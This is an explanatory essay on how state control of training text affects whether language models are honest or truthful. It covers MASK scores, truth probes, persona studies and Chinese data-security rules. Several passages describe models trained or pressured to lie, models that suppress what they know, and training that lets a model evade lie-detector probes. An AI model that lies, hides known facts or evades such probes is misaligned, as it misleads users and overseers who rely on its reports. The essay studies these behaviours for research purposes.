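# Honesty and truthfulness in AI models when a state controls the training data

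## What is the difference between an honest model and a truthful one?

An honest AI model states only what it believes, while a truthful one states only what is true. Researchers who build and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, want both properties, and the two often go together. For example, a model that has learned the boiling point of water and reports what it learned will give the right number. But a model that reports a false belief is honest without being truthful. A language model gets most of its beliefs from text that other people wrote and its developer collected, so anyone with power over that text has some power over the beliefs. Governments have this power because they run newspapers and block websites, and China's government also approves models before release. A model that learned from official text may sincerely repeat an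 official falsehood, and it would still meet a requirement to be honest.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Developers train a language model in two stages, and the first, called pretraining, is much larger. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this teaches the model grammar and style. It also teaches the model many facts, because storing the location of Paris helps it predict sentences about Paris. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. If every document that mentions an event gives the same false account of it, the model predicts those documents best by learning the false account.

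Developers then post-train the model. They show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that raters prefer, which shapes its tone, what it refuses and what it denies. Honesty training is post-training that aims to make a model report what it believes.

There is some direct evidence for this division of labour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared small open models, mostly with seven or eight billion weights, before and after post-training. To map where a model handles a fact, they gave it a true statement (Paris is in France) and a false one (Seattle is in France), copied pieces of its internal activity from the true run into the false run one at a time, and recorded which ones pushed its output from "false" towards "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of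 statements. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, while the direction that governs refusal changed. Post-training did add some new representations, though, and the study tested only simple facts, about cities, numbers and Spanish words, which nobody was trying to overwrite. The result therefore describes what usually happens, and a developer who set out to overwrite facts might get a different one.

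A government can act at either stage. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe rules that apply to both. China's 2023 measures on generative AI make companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data and require them to prevent forbidden content by screening and by retraining their models. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one developer, Baichuan, had set strict standards for crawling the web and stopped using questionable data sources, which changes what a model can learn. It also reported that other companies had sharpened the filters that block politically sensitive material, which change only what the user sees.

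Censorship can also shape a model by a slower route that requires no rule about AI. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little Chinese-language text on subjects such as protests, and *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, presents six studies of how government control of the media affects models. Someone who sees only a model's answers will struggle to tell these routes apart. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation policies all at once.

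### Three definitions

The vocabulary comes largely from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for rules on what AI systems may assert. They define three properties, each as a condition on every statement S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S). The system states S only if it believes S.
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S). The system believes S only if S is true.
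- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S). The system states S only if S is true.

A model that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. Because it is honest, it believes everything it states, and because it is undeluded, everything it believes is true. Everything it states is therefore true. Honesty alone guarantees only that the model believes its statements.

Truthfulness doesn't logically guarantee honesty either, since a system could state only truths and believe none of them. Evans and colleagues still expect that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest, presumably because a system that is right about everything it asserts, across many subjects, must be relying on accurate beliefs. They treat truthfulness and being undeluded as matters of degree, because nobody can say very much without ever being wrong, but they think complete honesty may be achievable.

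This distinction depends on what a model "believes". As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across contexts, using it in answers and reasoning and keeping to it when challenged. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates a model's honesty from its accuracy, uses a similar idea of facts that a model has consistently internalised. Where researchers cannot find out what a model takes to be true, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined".

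Beliefs also come in degrees, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a definition that allows for this. Let Y be the fact in question, o the information in front of the model, and Pr_A the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. An answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every rival answer y′,

and it is truthful if Y really does equal y. Honesty here means giving your best guess. A model that puts 70 per cent on a falsehood and 30 per cent on the truth is honest when it states the falsehood.

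### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks several models whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Soldiers did kill protesters, though estimates of the death toll differ widely. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) lists 200 dead according to Beijing's mayor, 2,700 according to an early estimate from China's Red Cross, and at least 10,000 according to a British diplomatic telegram that passed on a figure from a member of China's State Council.

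The models below are invented, and so is the flatly false claim some of them repeat, that nobody died. The Chinese government's real account has been more evasive. The mayor admitted to 200 deaths. A month later an army political officer told foreign attachés that stray bullets had caused the deaths, that the army had shot no one, and that nobody had died on Tiananmen itself. By 2001, according to Human Rights Watch (2009), a Foreign Ministry spokesman was defending the use of deadly force as "timely and resolute". A model that learned all of these claims would be right about some things and wrong about others, which is realistic but makes for a poor illustration.

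| Model | What it believes | Its answer | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Soldiers killed protesters | "No, nobody died." | No | No |
| Sincerely mistaken | Nobody died | "No, nobody died." | Yes | No |
| Uninformed | Nothing either way | "I have no record of this." | Yes | Yes |
| Slanted | Soldiers killed protesters | "The mayor put the dead at 200. The Foreign Ministry later called the measures timely and resolute." | Yes | Yes, in the narrow sense |
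| Mistaken, with a true script | Nobody died | "Yes, soldiers killed protesters." | No | Yes |

The labels apply to one answer each. To call a whole system honest or truthful, one would have to look at everything it asserts.

The suppressing model learned the true account in pretraining, and its developers then trained it to deny or avoid the subject. The sincerely mistaken model learned from text that claimed nobody died. Both give the same answer, word for word, so a user cannot tell from it which model produced it. They need different repairs, because the suppressing model would give the true account if it reported its beliefs, while the mistaken model already reports its beliefs and they are false.

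A suppressing model can also change the subject or refuse to answer without violating honesty or truthfulness, because both restrict only what a model asserts. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no beliefs that made no statements would satisfy all three of their definitions, and they want developers to aim as well for models that will state a truth when asked. But "I have no record of this" is an assertion about the model itself, which is true if the model is uninformed and a lie if it is suppressing what it knows.

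News coverage can easily confuse these cases. CBS News, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, describes the Chinese model Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square", which would make it uninformed. That seems wrong, at least for the Qwen3 models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that these models often produced falsehoods on such subjects but occasionally answered correctly, which is hard to do without knowing the facts.

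The uninformed model gets two yeses only because it admits that it lacks the information. Models often give an answer anyway. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, it replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have lacked information about Liu, or its training may have steered it away from the topic. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which. The two definitions of honesty also disagree about models that answer without the information. If a model is split evenly between two answers, either one passes the test of Friedl and colleagues because it counts as the model's best guess, but both fail the test of Evans and colleagues because the model believes neither.

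Every sentence the slanted model writes is true, and the model believes each one, yet a reader comes away with the lowest death toll, a favourable description and no idea that anyone disputes either. Evans and colleagues separate narrow truthfulness, which only forbids falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also forbids using true statements to mislead. They base their proposal on the narrow kind because the broad kind is too vague to enforce, so the proposal allows slanted answers. Real models give such answers. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and spoke of managing the internet in accordance with the law. Pan and Xu scored replies like that as completely inaccurate because they omit the key parts of the correct answer, but a narrow truthfulness rule might well have allowed this one.

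The last row is included mainly for completeness. In this case, a model has a false belief, but its developer has trained it to recite the right answer anyway. Users get the truth on that question, but the model can still reason from the false belief on questions the training didn't cover.

### Why a sincere model can be wrong

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show that honest error comes from either bad information or a false belief that keeps someone from using good information. One referee makes the wrong offside call because he trusts his linesmen, who are mistaken. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has excellent linesmen but has convinced himself that they take bribes, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. He is also honest, because he really believes they take bribes.

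They then prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem is present. In almost all environments of the type they study, if the information available to an agent settles the answer, the agent's best guess is always correct above some level of capability. Above that level, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

They do not discuss censorship, but it can undermine either condition. If a state removes every trace of an event, the model is like the trusting referee, and making it more capable will not help. If traces survive amid a mass of official text that dismisses them as foreign slander, the model is more like the suspicious referee, and greater capability ought to help. But Friedl and colleagues measure capability by how close an agent's expected score stays to that of the best possible policy as conditions in the real environment change. A model can become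 very good at predicting official text without becoming capable in that sense.

### The objection to requiring honesty alone

Evans and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a regulator to require honesty and leave developers to make sure a model's beliefs are true, even if honesty and true beliefs together yield truth. Their argument applies more strongly to a state than to the companies they had in mind.

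Evans and colleagues' central point is that a model can satisfy an honesty rule in two ways. If somebody benefits when a model asserts a falsehood, the model can follow the rule by no longer asserting it or by coming to believe it. The second can happen by accident if training rewards both honesty and the false statement, since a model that believes the falsehood earns both rewards. They call this "strategic delusion". A developer may also cause it on purpose. They think that might be even more harmful, because the developer could deploy the system where its delusions mislead users most and cause the system the least trouble. A false belief about how many people died in 1989 fits that description fairly well, since it doesn't affect a model's ability to write code or plan a holiday.

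Evans and colleagues also consider a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say the company lied, even though she did not. They worry that large networks of AI systems could likewise produce falsehoods without breaking an honesty rule, because no identifiable part ever states anything it disbelieves. A model trained on state-approved text is in much the same position as the spokesperson, with the officials who approved the text as her better-informed colleagues. But the public can hold her company responsible as a single body, whereas the ministry that censors the web and the firm that trains on it may have no dealings with each other, and the firm's engineers may believe the text themselves.

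Evans and colleagues still think a scheme for certifying honest systems could be an important part of a wider standard. But their best guess is that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient, and they prefer standards based on whether a statement is true.

Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) between two basic virtues of truth, sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity means that what you say reveals what you believe, and accuracy means that you do your best to acquire true beliefs. Sincerity is close to honesty in the sense of Evans and colleagues, but accuracy is weaker than being undeluded, because you can do your best and still believe something false. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who shouts that a bear is coming when it is really an enemy in a bear costume. The warning is false even though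 it is sincere and about as careful as anyone could ask.

Williams was writing about people, who can look for evidence themselves. A model in pretraining does not choose its documents. If accuracy is a matter of taking care over evidence, that care is mostly up to whoever assembles the text. A state that controls the text can therefore make a model inaccurate without affecting its sincerity.

### The argument

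Honesty training should affect the five models in the table differently. It should get the suppressing model to tell what it knows and the uninformed model to admit that it knows nothing. It would do little to reduce slant, since the slanted model already believes what it states. It would make the model with a true script less truthful, since that model believes nobody died and would say so instead of following the script. It seems to have no effect on the sincerely mistaken model.

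Rewarding truth directly may not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues return to the trusting referee and suppose that he earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms after the match. His linesmen are still his only source of information, so his best policy is to follow them, and the reward makes him honest without removing his mistakes.

That suggests an argument with a pessimistic conclusion. Its steps follow from one another if "fixes" means "fixes completely", but each premise becomes less plausible if the word means anything less.

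1. Training text fixes what a model believes. This fails if a model can discount an official source, or piece together a missing event from what the text still contains.
2. The state fixes the training text. This fails to the extent that developers use foreign sources, or that the true account survives in places the censors did not reach.
3. Honesty training only matches a model's statements to its beliefs. This fails if the training changes the beliefs as well.
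4. So the state's account survives honesty training, and the model goes on repeating it in good faith.

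## How can anyone tell what a language model believes?

To check whether a model is honest, you need to know what it believes, and nobody can simply look that up. Without a way to ascribe beliefs to a model, calling it honest has no definite meaning, and you can't distinguish a model that hides the killings of June 1989 from one that sincerely denies them.

### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs to find. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, discuss two well-known versions of this view. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which, so it has no notion of truth or falsehood. He accepted that a model stores knowledge,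 but only as an encyclopedia does, and people who say that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is don't mean it literally.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the parrot argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs beliefs about companies to get them. Keeping track of which claims are true might likewise help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the parrot argument, along with two other sceptical challenges. None of this proves that models have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the question is largely empirical. If models track truth because it helps them predict text, training on text that a state controls should push them towards the truth mainly on subjects where that text is mostly true.

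If the sceptics are right, the concept of truthfulness still works, because its definition doesn't refer to belief, but the concept of honesty stops being useful. A model without beliefs would break the honesty condition of Evans and colleagues whenever it asserted anything. Yet it could never lie under the definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, which counts a statement as a lie only if it differs from what the model believes.

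Even if we don't call anything in a language model a belief, we can still ask whether its weights contain the true account of 1989 and whether further training could bring it out. The difference between hidden and false information is like that between an encyclopedia whose publisher has glued two pages together, which a reader can separate with a knife, and one with a false entry.

### From behaviour to internal representations

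One approach is to ascribe to a system whatever beliefs best explain and predict its competent behaviour. If a model is asked for directions from the south of France to the capital and gives a route to Paris, it is useful to say the model believes Paris is the capital. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and it doesn't require anyone to work out what is going on inside the system.

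The same two philosophers doubt that behaviour is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that you can learn which of two claims a person finds likelier by offering her a dollar if one is true or a dollar if the other is, and seeing which bet she takes. A model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. Models now run software and carry out long tasks, so there is more behaviour to go on than there was in 2024, but most of the evidence still consists of text produced in response to a prompt. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an open model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, and they set four standards for counting one as belief. Each is a matter of degree:

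- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rephrasing. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on numbers.
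- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The accuracy standard applies only to suitable test questions, so a model can meet it and still be sincerely mistaken about other things. Similarly, someone learning to interpret an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. Once a method works on easy questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that whoever controls a model's training data could, like Descartes' demon, trick it into terrible beliefs. For models trained on specially curated text, they suggest it might be better to ask whether beliefs are reasonable given the evidence. But if a state curates only text about politics and history, researchers can still test accuracy on subjects such as chemistry and geography.

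### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK takes the behavioural route. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). The test goes as follows:

1. Ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, or the model lacks the knowledge, record "no belief".
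2. Give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to state a falsehood. For example, the prompt might ask it to continue a draft that already contains one.
3. Have another language model work out what each reply commits the tested model to, and record evasive replies separately.
4. Compare the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model lied. Then compare the belief with the fact, which gives accuracy.

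The procedure seems to detect real lying. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answers matched MASK's classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples (26.6 per cent) and Grok 2 on the largest (63 per cent). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In a post about the work, the researchers were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it falls.

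That caution seems right. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model with no beliefs also scores well. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on only 13.1 per cent of examples but was explicitly honest on only 13.9 per cent. When the researchers dropped the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared on a stricter version that gave each model ten chances to lie.

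Newer scores are much higher for some developers. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, scores range from about 42 to 96 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 53. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's results summary, gives 95.4 for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert falsehoods that it judges to be fairly harmless. This fits the MASK team's view that honesty scores depend on design choices and fine-tuning as well as on a model's capabilities.

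### A suppressed fact looks like a false belief

When MASK tests the suppressing model, the model answers the neutral question about June 1989 with "No, nobody died" all three times, and it answers the related questions to match. MASK therefore records a belief that nobody died. The model gives the same answer under pressure, so MASK classifies it as honest but inaccurate, the same result as for the sincerely mistaken model.

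MASK treats a model's answer as its belief when the prompt applies no pressure. But if a developer has trained a model to deny something, such as the killings, the pressure is in the weights, and a neutral prompt doesn't remove it. MASK then records the denial as the model's belief, so repeating it doesn't lower the honesty score. If the model sometimes tells the truth, as Casademunt and colleagues found with Qwen3, its answers conflict and MASK records "no belief", which never counts as a lie. Refusals don't count as lies either.

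Other methods have the same problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right at other times. A thoroughly suppressed model never does, so its false replies wouldn't count as lies. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, treat a model as knowing an answer if it gives the correct one often enough, and train it to say that it can't answer other questions. This method has no category for sincere false beliefs. It would teach a mistaken model to withhold its false answer, which is better for users but requires a trainer who has the right answers. It would also teach a suppressing model to claim not to know something it knows.

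To tell suppression from sincere false belief, you need a question where the fact matters but which the suppression training didn't cover. For example, you could ask why Western governments stopped selling arms to China in the summer of 1989. A model that is suppressing the fact might give the real reason, while one that sincerely believes nobody died would need another explanation. With an open model, you could also question the version from before post-training. If that version describes the killings and the released one denies them, suppression is more likely, because ordinary post-training did little to change how models handled facts in the study by Du and colleagues.

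In such tests, one detailed true answer that the model could hardly have guessed is strong evidence that it has learned the true account. Even a hundred false answers are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because thorough suppression could also produce them. This is the main reason to examine the model's internals as well.

### How a truth probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. To build a truth probe, researchers collect thousands of statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the last word's activations at a late layer, since these can carry information from all the words before it. The probe receives only these activations and outputs a value between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts the probe until its outputs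 match the labels, and the researchers then test it on a subject left out of its training.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe of this type, designed by Azaria and Mitchell, on a model with 33 billion weights. At one layer, the probe classified 82 per cent of scientific statements correctly without having trained on that subject. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Training it on the original scientific statements and on negated sentences about companies raised this only to 57 per cent. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

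A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn a property that correlates with it, just as an image classifier may learn to tell cows from camels by looking for grass or sand. To label statements reliably, researchers have to choose settled, uncontroversial ones, and among those, many other properties correlate with truth. The probe might be detecting "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks".

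This matters more under censorship. On facts like the atomic number of scandium, the official account and the truth agree, so "true", "treated as true by this model" and "asserted by most of the training text" all get the same labels. They would get different labels on sentences about June 1989, but the probe has not been trained on those. Suppose a model has read many official denials but worked out from other evidence that they are false. A probe that tracks what the text asserts would wrongly indicate that the model believes them. Even a perfect probe would reveal only what the model believes, so if the model were sincerely mistaken, "nobody died" should register as true.

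Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels, which is attractive when people dispute what the right labels are. Their method takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term makes the two values add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes satisfied the formula very well, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The probes had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

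There is also a problem in principle. For any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

Coherence alone cannot identify truth, because "true and commonly believed" and "true and acceptable to the ministry" are just as coherent as "true".

Later work has dealt better with negation. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the language model than to the probe. But a probe that handles negation may still be tracking consensus, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) repeats the worry that probes find whichever beliefs are common in the training data.

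Part of the answer is Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" standard, which counts a representation as a belief only if the model uses it. If you predicted share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, your predictions would draw on what he tells you, but they wouldn't be his beliefs, and he wouldn't act on them. A probe can likewise extract information from a model that the model itself doesn't use. To check, researchers can alter the representation that the probe found and see whether the model's answers change. If pushing "nobody died" towards "false" changed what the model wrote about the arms embargo, that would be decent evidence that they had found a belief.

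Probes also do worst when a model's lying comes from training, as a censored model's would. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie and verified from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. The paper found that most existing models trained to lie fail this check. When a prompt told models to lie, all four detectors tested worked better on more capable models. When the lying came from training, the probes and a detector based on output probabilities became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

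A determined developer can train a model to evade this kind of readout, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows. No truth probe is designed to detect slant, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without stating a falsehood.

### When the answer depends on the language or the persona

A model might write in English that soldiers killed protesters and in Chinese that nobody died. It might believe the English answer and have learned to deny it in Chinese, which would make it dishonest in Chinese. It might instead have learned a different account from the text in each language and never connected them. In that case it has two beliefs and is honest in both languages, though truthful in only one. It might also have no belief on the matter.

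Under a strict reading of the definition of belief used so far, the model believes neither claim, because it doesn't treat either as true across contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard supports the same conclusion, since translation is a kind of rephrasing. That seems too strict, because people hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. If a model consistently reasons from the denial when it works in Chinese, saying that it believes the denial in Chinese helps predict what it will do. But if it denies the killings in Chinese and then uses them to explain the arms embargo, also in Chinese, it seems to be stating the denial without believing it.

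Researchers have run a similar test on personas. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They measured how far each character's false beliefs moved on a truth probe's scale, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also checked whether the model defended a claim after hearing that many experts disagree, and whether it reasoned from the claim later. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

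| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended | Reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a deeper method that also trains the model on the character's worldview and introspection. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely, without any role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment on different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the last row is only roughly comparable to the others.

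A model lightly trained to play Darwin seems to hold one belief and perform another. It often took back the false claim while staying in character. Deeper training produced something closer to conviction and made the model deny modern facts much more often. The probe readings need some care, because a statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, that many probes do badly on personas with false views, especially when separating right from wrong answers given by the same persona. For the lightly trained characters, though, the behavioural tests support the same conclusion as the probe.

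A government spokesman is also a character, and the training data of a model trained on official text contains many examples of one. If these results carry over, a model that a developer lightly trains to answer like a spokesman will mostly be playing a role and will still believe the true account. Heavier training might begin to change what the model believes, so a model that had been suppressing the truth could become sincerely mistaken without any change to its pretraining text.

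## How does a state shape the text that models learn from?

A government can control what the country's press and websites publish, make rules for developers, supply approved text, or publish so much that crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training, are bound to pick it up. Only the rules require authority over developers, so the other methods work on any model that learns from the open web, including American ones. The pessimistic argument about honesty training assumes that the state determines the training text. That assumption seems too strong, because states skew the text heavily on some subjects and in some languages, but very little elsewhere.

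### Control of the press and the web

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, scripts news articles that newspapers reprint with light changes. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, covers 11 million articles that 700 newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. Over that decade, scripted articles rose from 6 to 8 per cent of articles in Party newspapers and from 4 to 6 per cent in commercial ones. By 2021 they made up a fifth of front-page articles, and during sensitive political events they exceeded half of all articles. The popular news portal Sina.com ran two or three on its homepage every day.

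A crawler may collect the same state media article from hundreds of sites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), the sociologist Brandon Stewart describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary webpages until it looks like part of the general background. Developers try to remove duplicates, but many remain. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a pair of large open training corpora whose makers removed duplicates only within each crawl. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million articles.

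Li and colleagues found these articles by matching web addresses against a database of state media, which also rates how far each government controls its outlets. The share of state media varies enormously by language:

| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
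| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

In Russian the share is only 1.0 per cent, and in Chinese 0.2 per cent, because those languages have so much other text. Where a language has little text online, one or two governments can supply much of the text a model learns from. The figures count the outlets of every state, so some of the Uyghur share may not be Chinese government text. State control also doesn't imply falsehood. For example, the database reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled in 2025, and the United States has more state media pages in the English corpus than any other country.

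State media make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of each crawl in the English corpus, but state-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking crawlers, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled ones changed far less. Controlled media can therefore gain a larger share of the training text without publishing more.

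One state's outlets can supply far more text on a disputed subject than the other's. To compare Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets, Li and colleagues drew on 215,984 English-language articles from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian side. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. If a model were trained only on these articles, the Russian wording would appear far more often in its training data.

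State text also spreads through outlets the state doesn't run. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traces how quotations spread between news organisations. When other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the earlier use caused the later one in an estimated 24.2 per cent of cases on average. The figure was about the same for the radio station Echo of Moscow, which the study cites as an example of how an independent outlet can pick up state media's sources. A search for state media websites would miss this influence.

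### Rules on training text

China goes further and regulates what developers may train on. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English, took effect in August 2023 with the agreement of six other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids them to generate content that incites subversion or harms the country's image, and the same sentence forbids "false and harmful information". The measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't bind a foreign company that offers none there.

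The detailed rules on training text are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. It sets out roughly this procedure for pretraining data:

1. Assess each source before collecting from it. No more than 5 per cent of its content may be illegal or harmful.
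2. Sample the collected data and check it again. Drop any source that exceeds 5 per cent.
3. Filter all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. Keep a separate keyword list for each language.
4. If some of the data is foreign, include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch.
5. Check the result. In a random sample of at least 4,000 items that people read, 96 per cent must be free of risky content. In a sample of at least a tenth of the data that software scans, 98 per cent must be.

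"Illegal or harmful" here refers to 29 risks listed in a companion standard. Some would worry any regulator, but safety in the 2024 draft also meant removing criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a Georgetown University centre.

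Keyword filtering probably affects a model differently from press control. A filter that looks for references to the killings of June 1989 removes pages that deny them as well as pages that describe them, which tends to leave a model uninformed. But official accounts that avoid the forbidden words would be more likely to get through, and the model would then learn about the event mainly from those accounts.

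The standard also requires developers to assess the data's 真实性, a word that can mean authenticity or truthfulness. It gives no criterion for the assessment, and the evaluator only has to confirm that one took place. The limits on prohibited content are far more precise than anything in the standard about truth.

It's hard to know how strictly developers follow these requirements. The standard is formally a recommended one, and Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped draft it, so it may stay fairly close to what large companies were already doing. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation of the companion standard, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. Even with full compliance, a corpus of 100 million documents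 could pass the final software scan while containing nearly two million documents that the scan would flag.

### Official corpora and flooding

Governments can also add text. The Interim Measures call for public platforms that provide training data, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has assembled a "mainstream values corpus" for AI developers. A developer who has to answer for every source has a reason to use text that a Party newspaper has already approved. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this material each model was trained on.

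A government with no influence over a developer can instead try to flood the web with its own content. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. She says state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and optimise their stories for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Her statement concerns intent and doesn't show how many of the claims models learn. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect it in future. Both can be true, because Waight and colleagues studied ordinary state media, which governments produce for human readers anyway.

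### Does state text change what models write?

The best evidence that it does comes from the six studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026.

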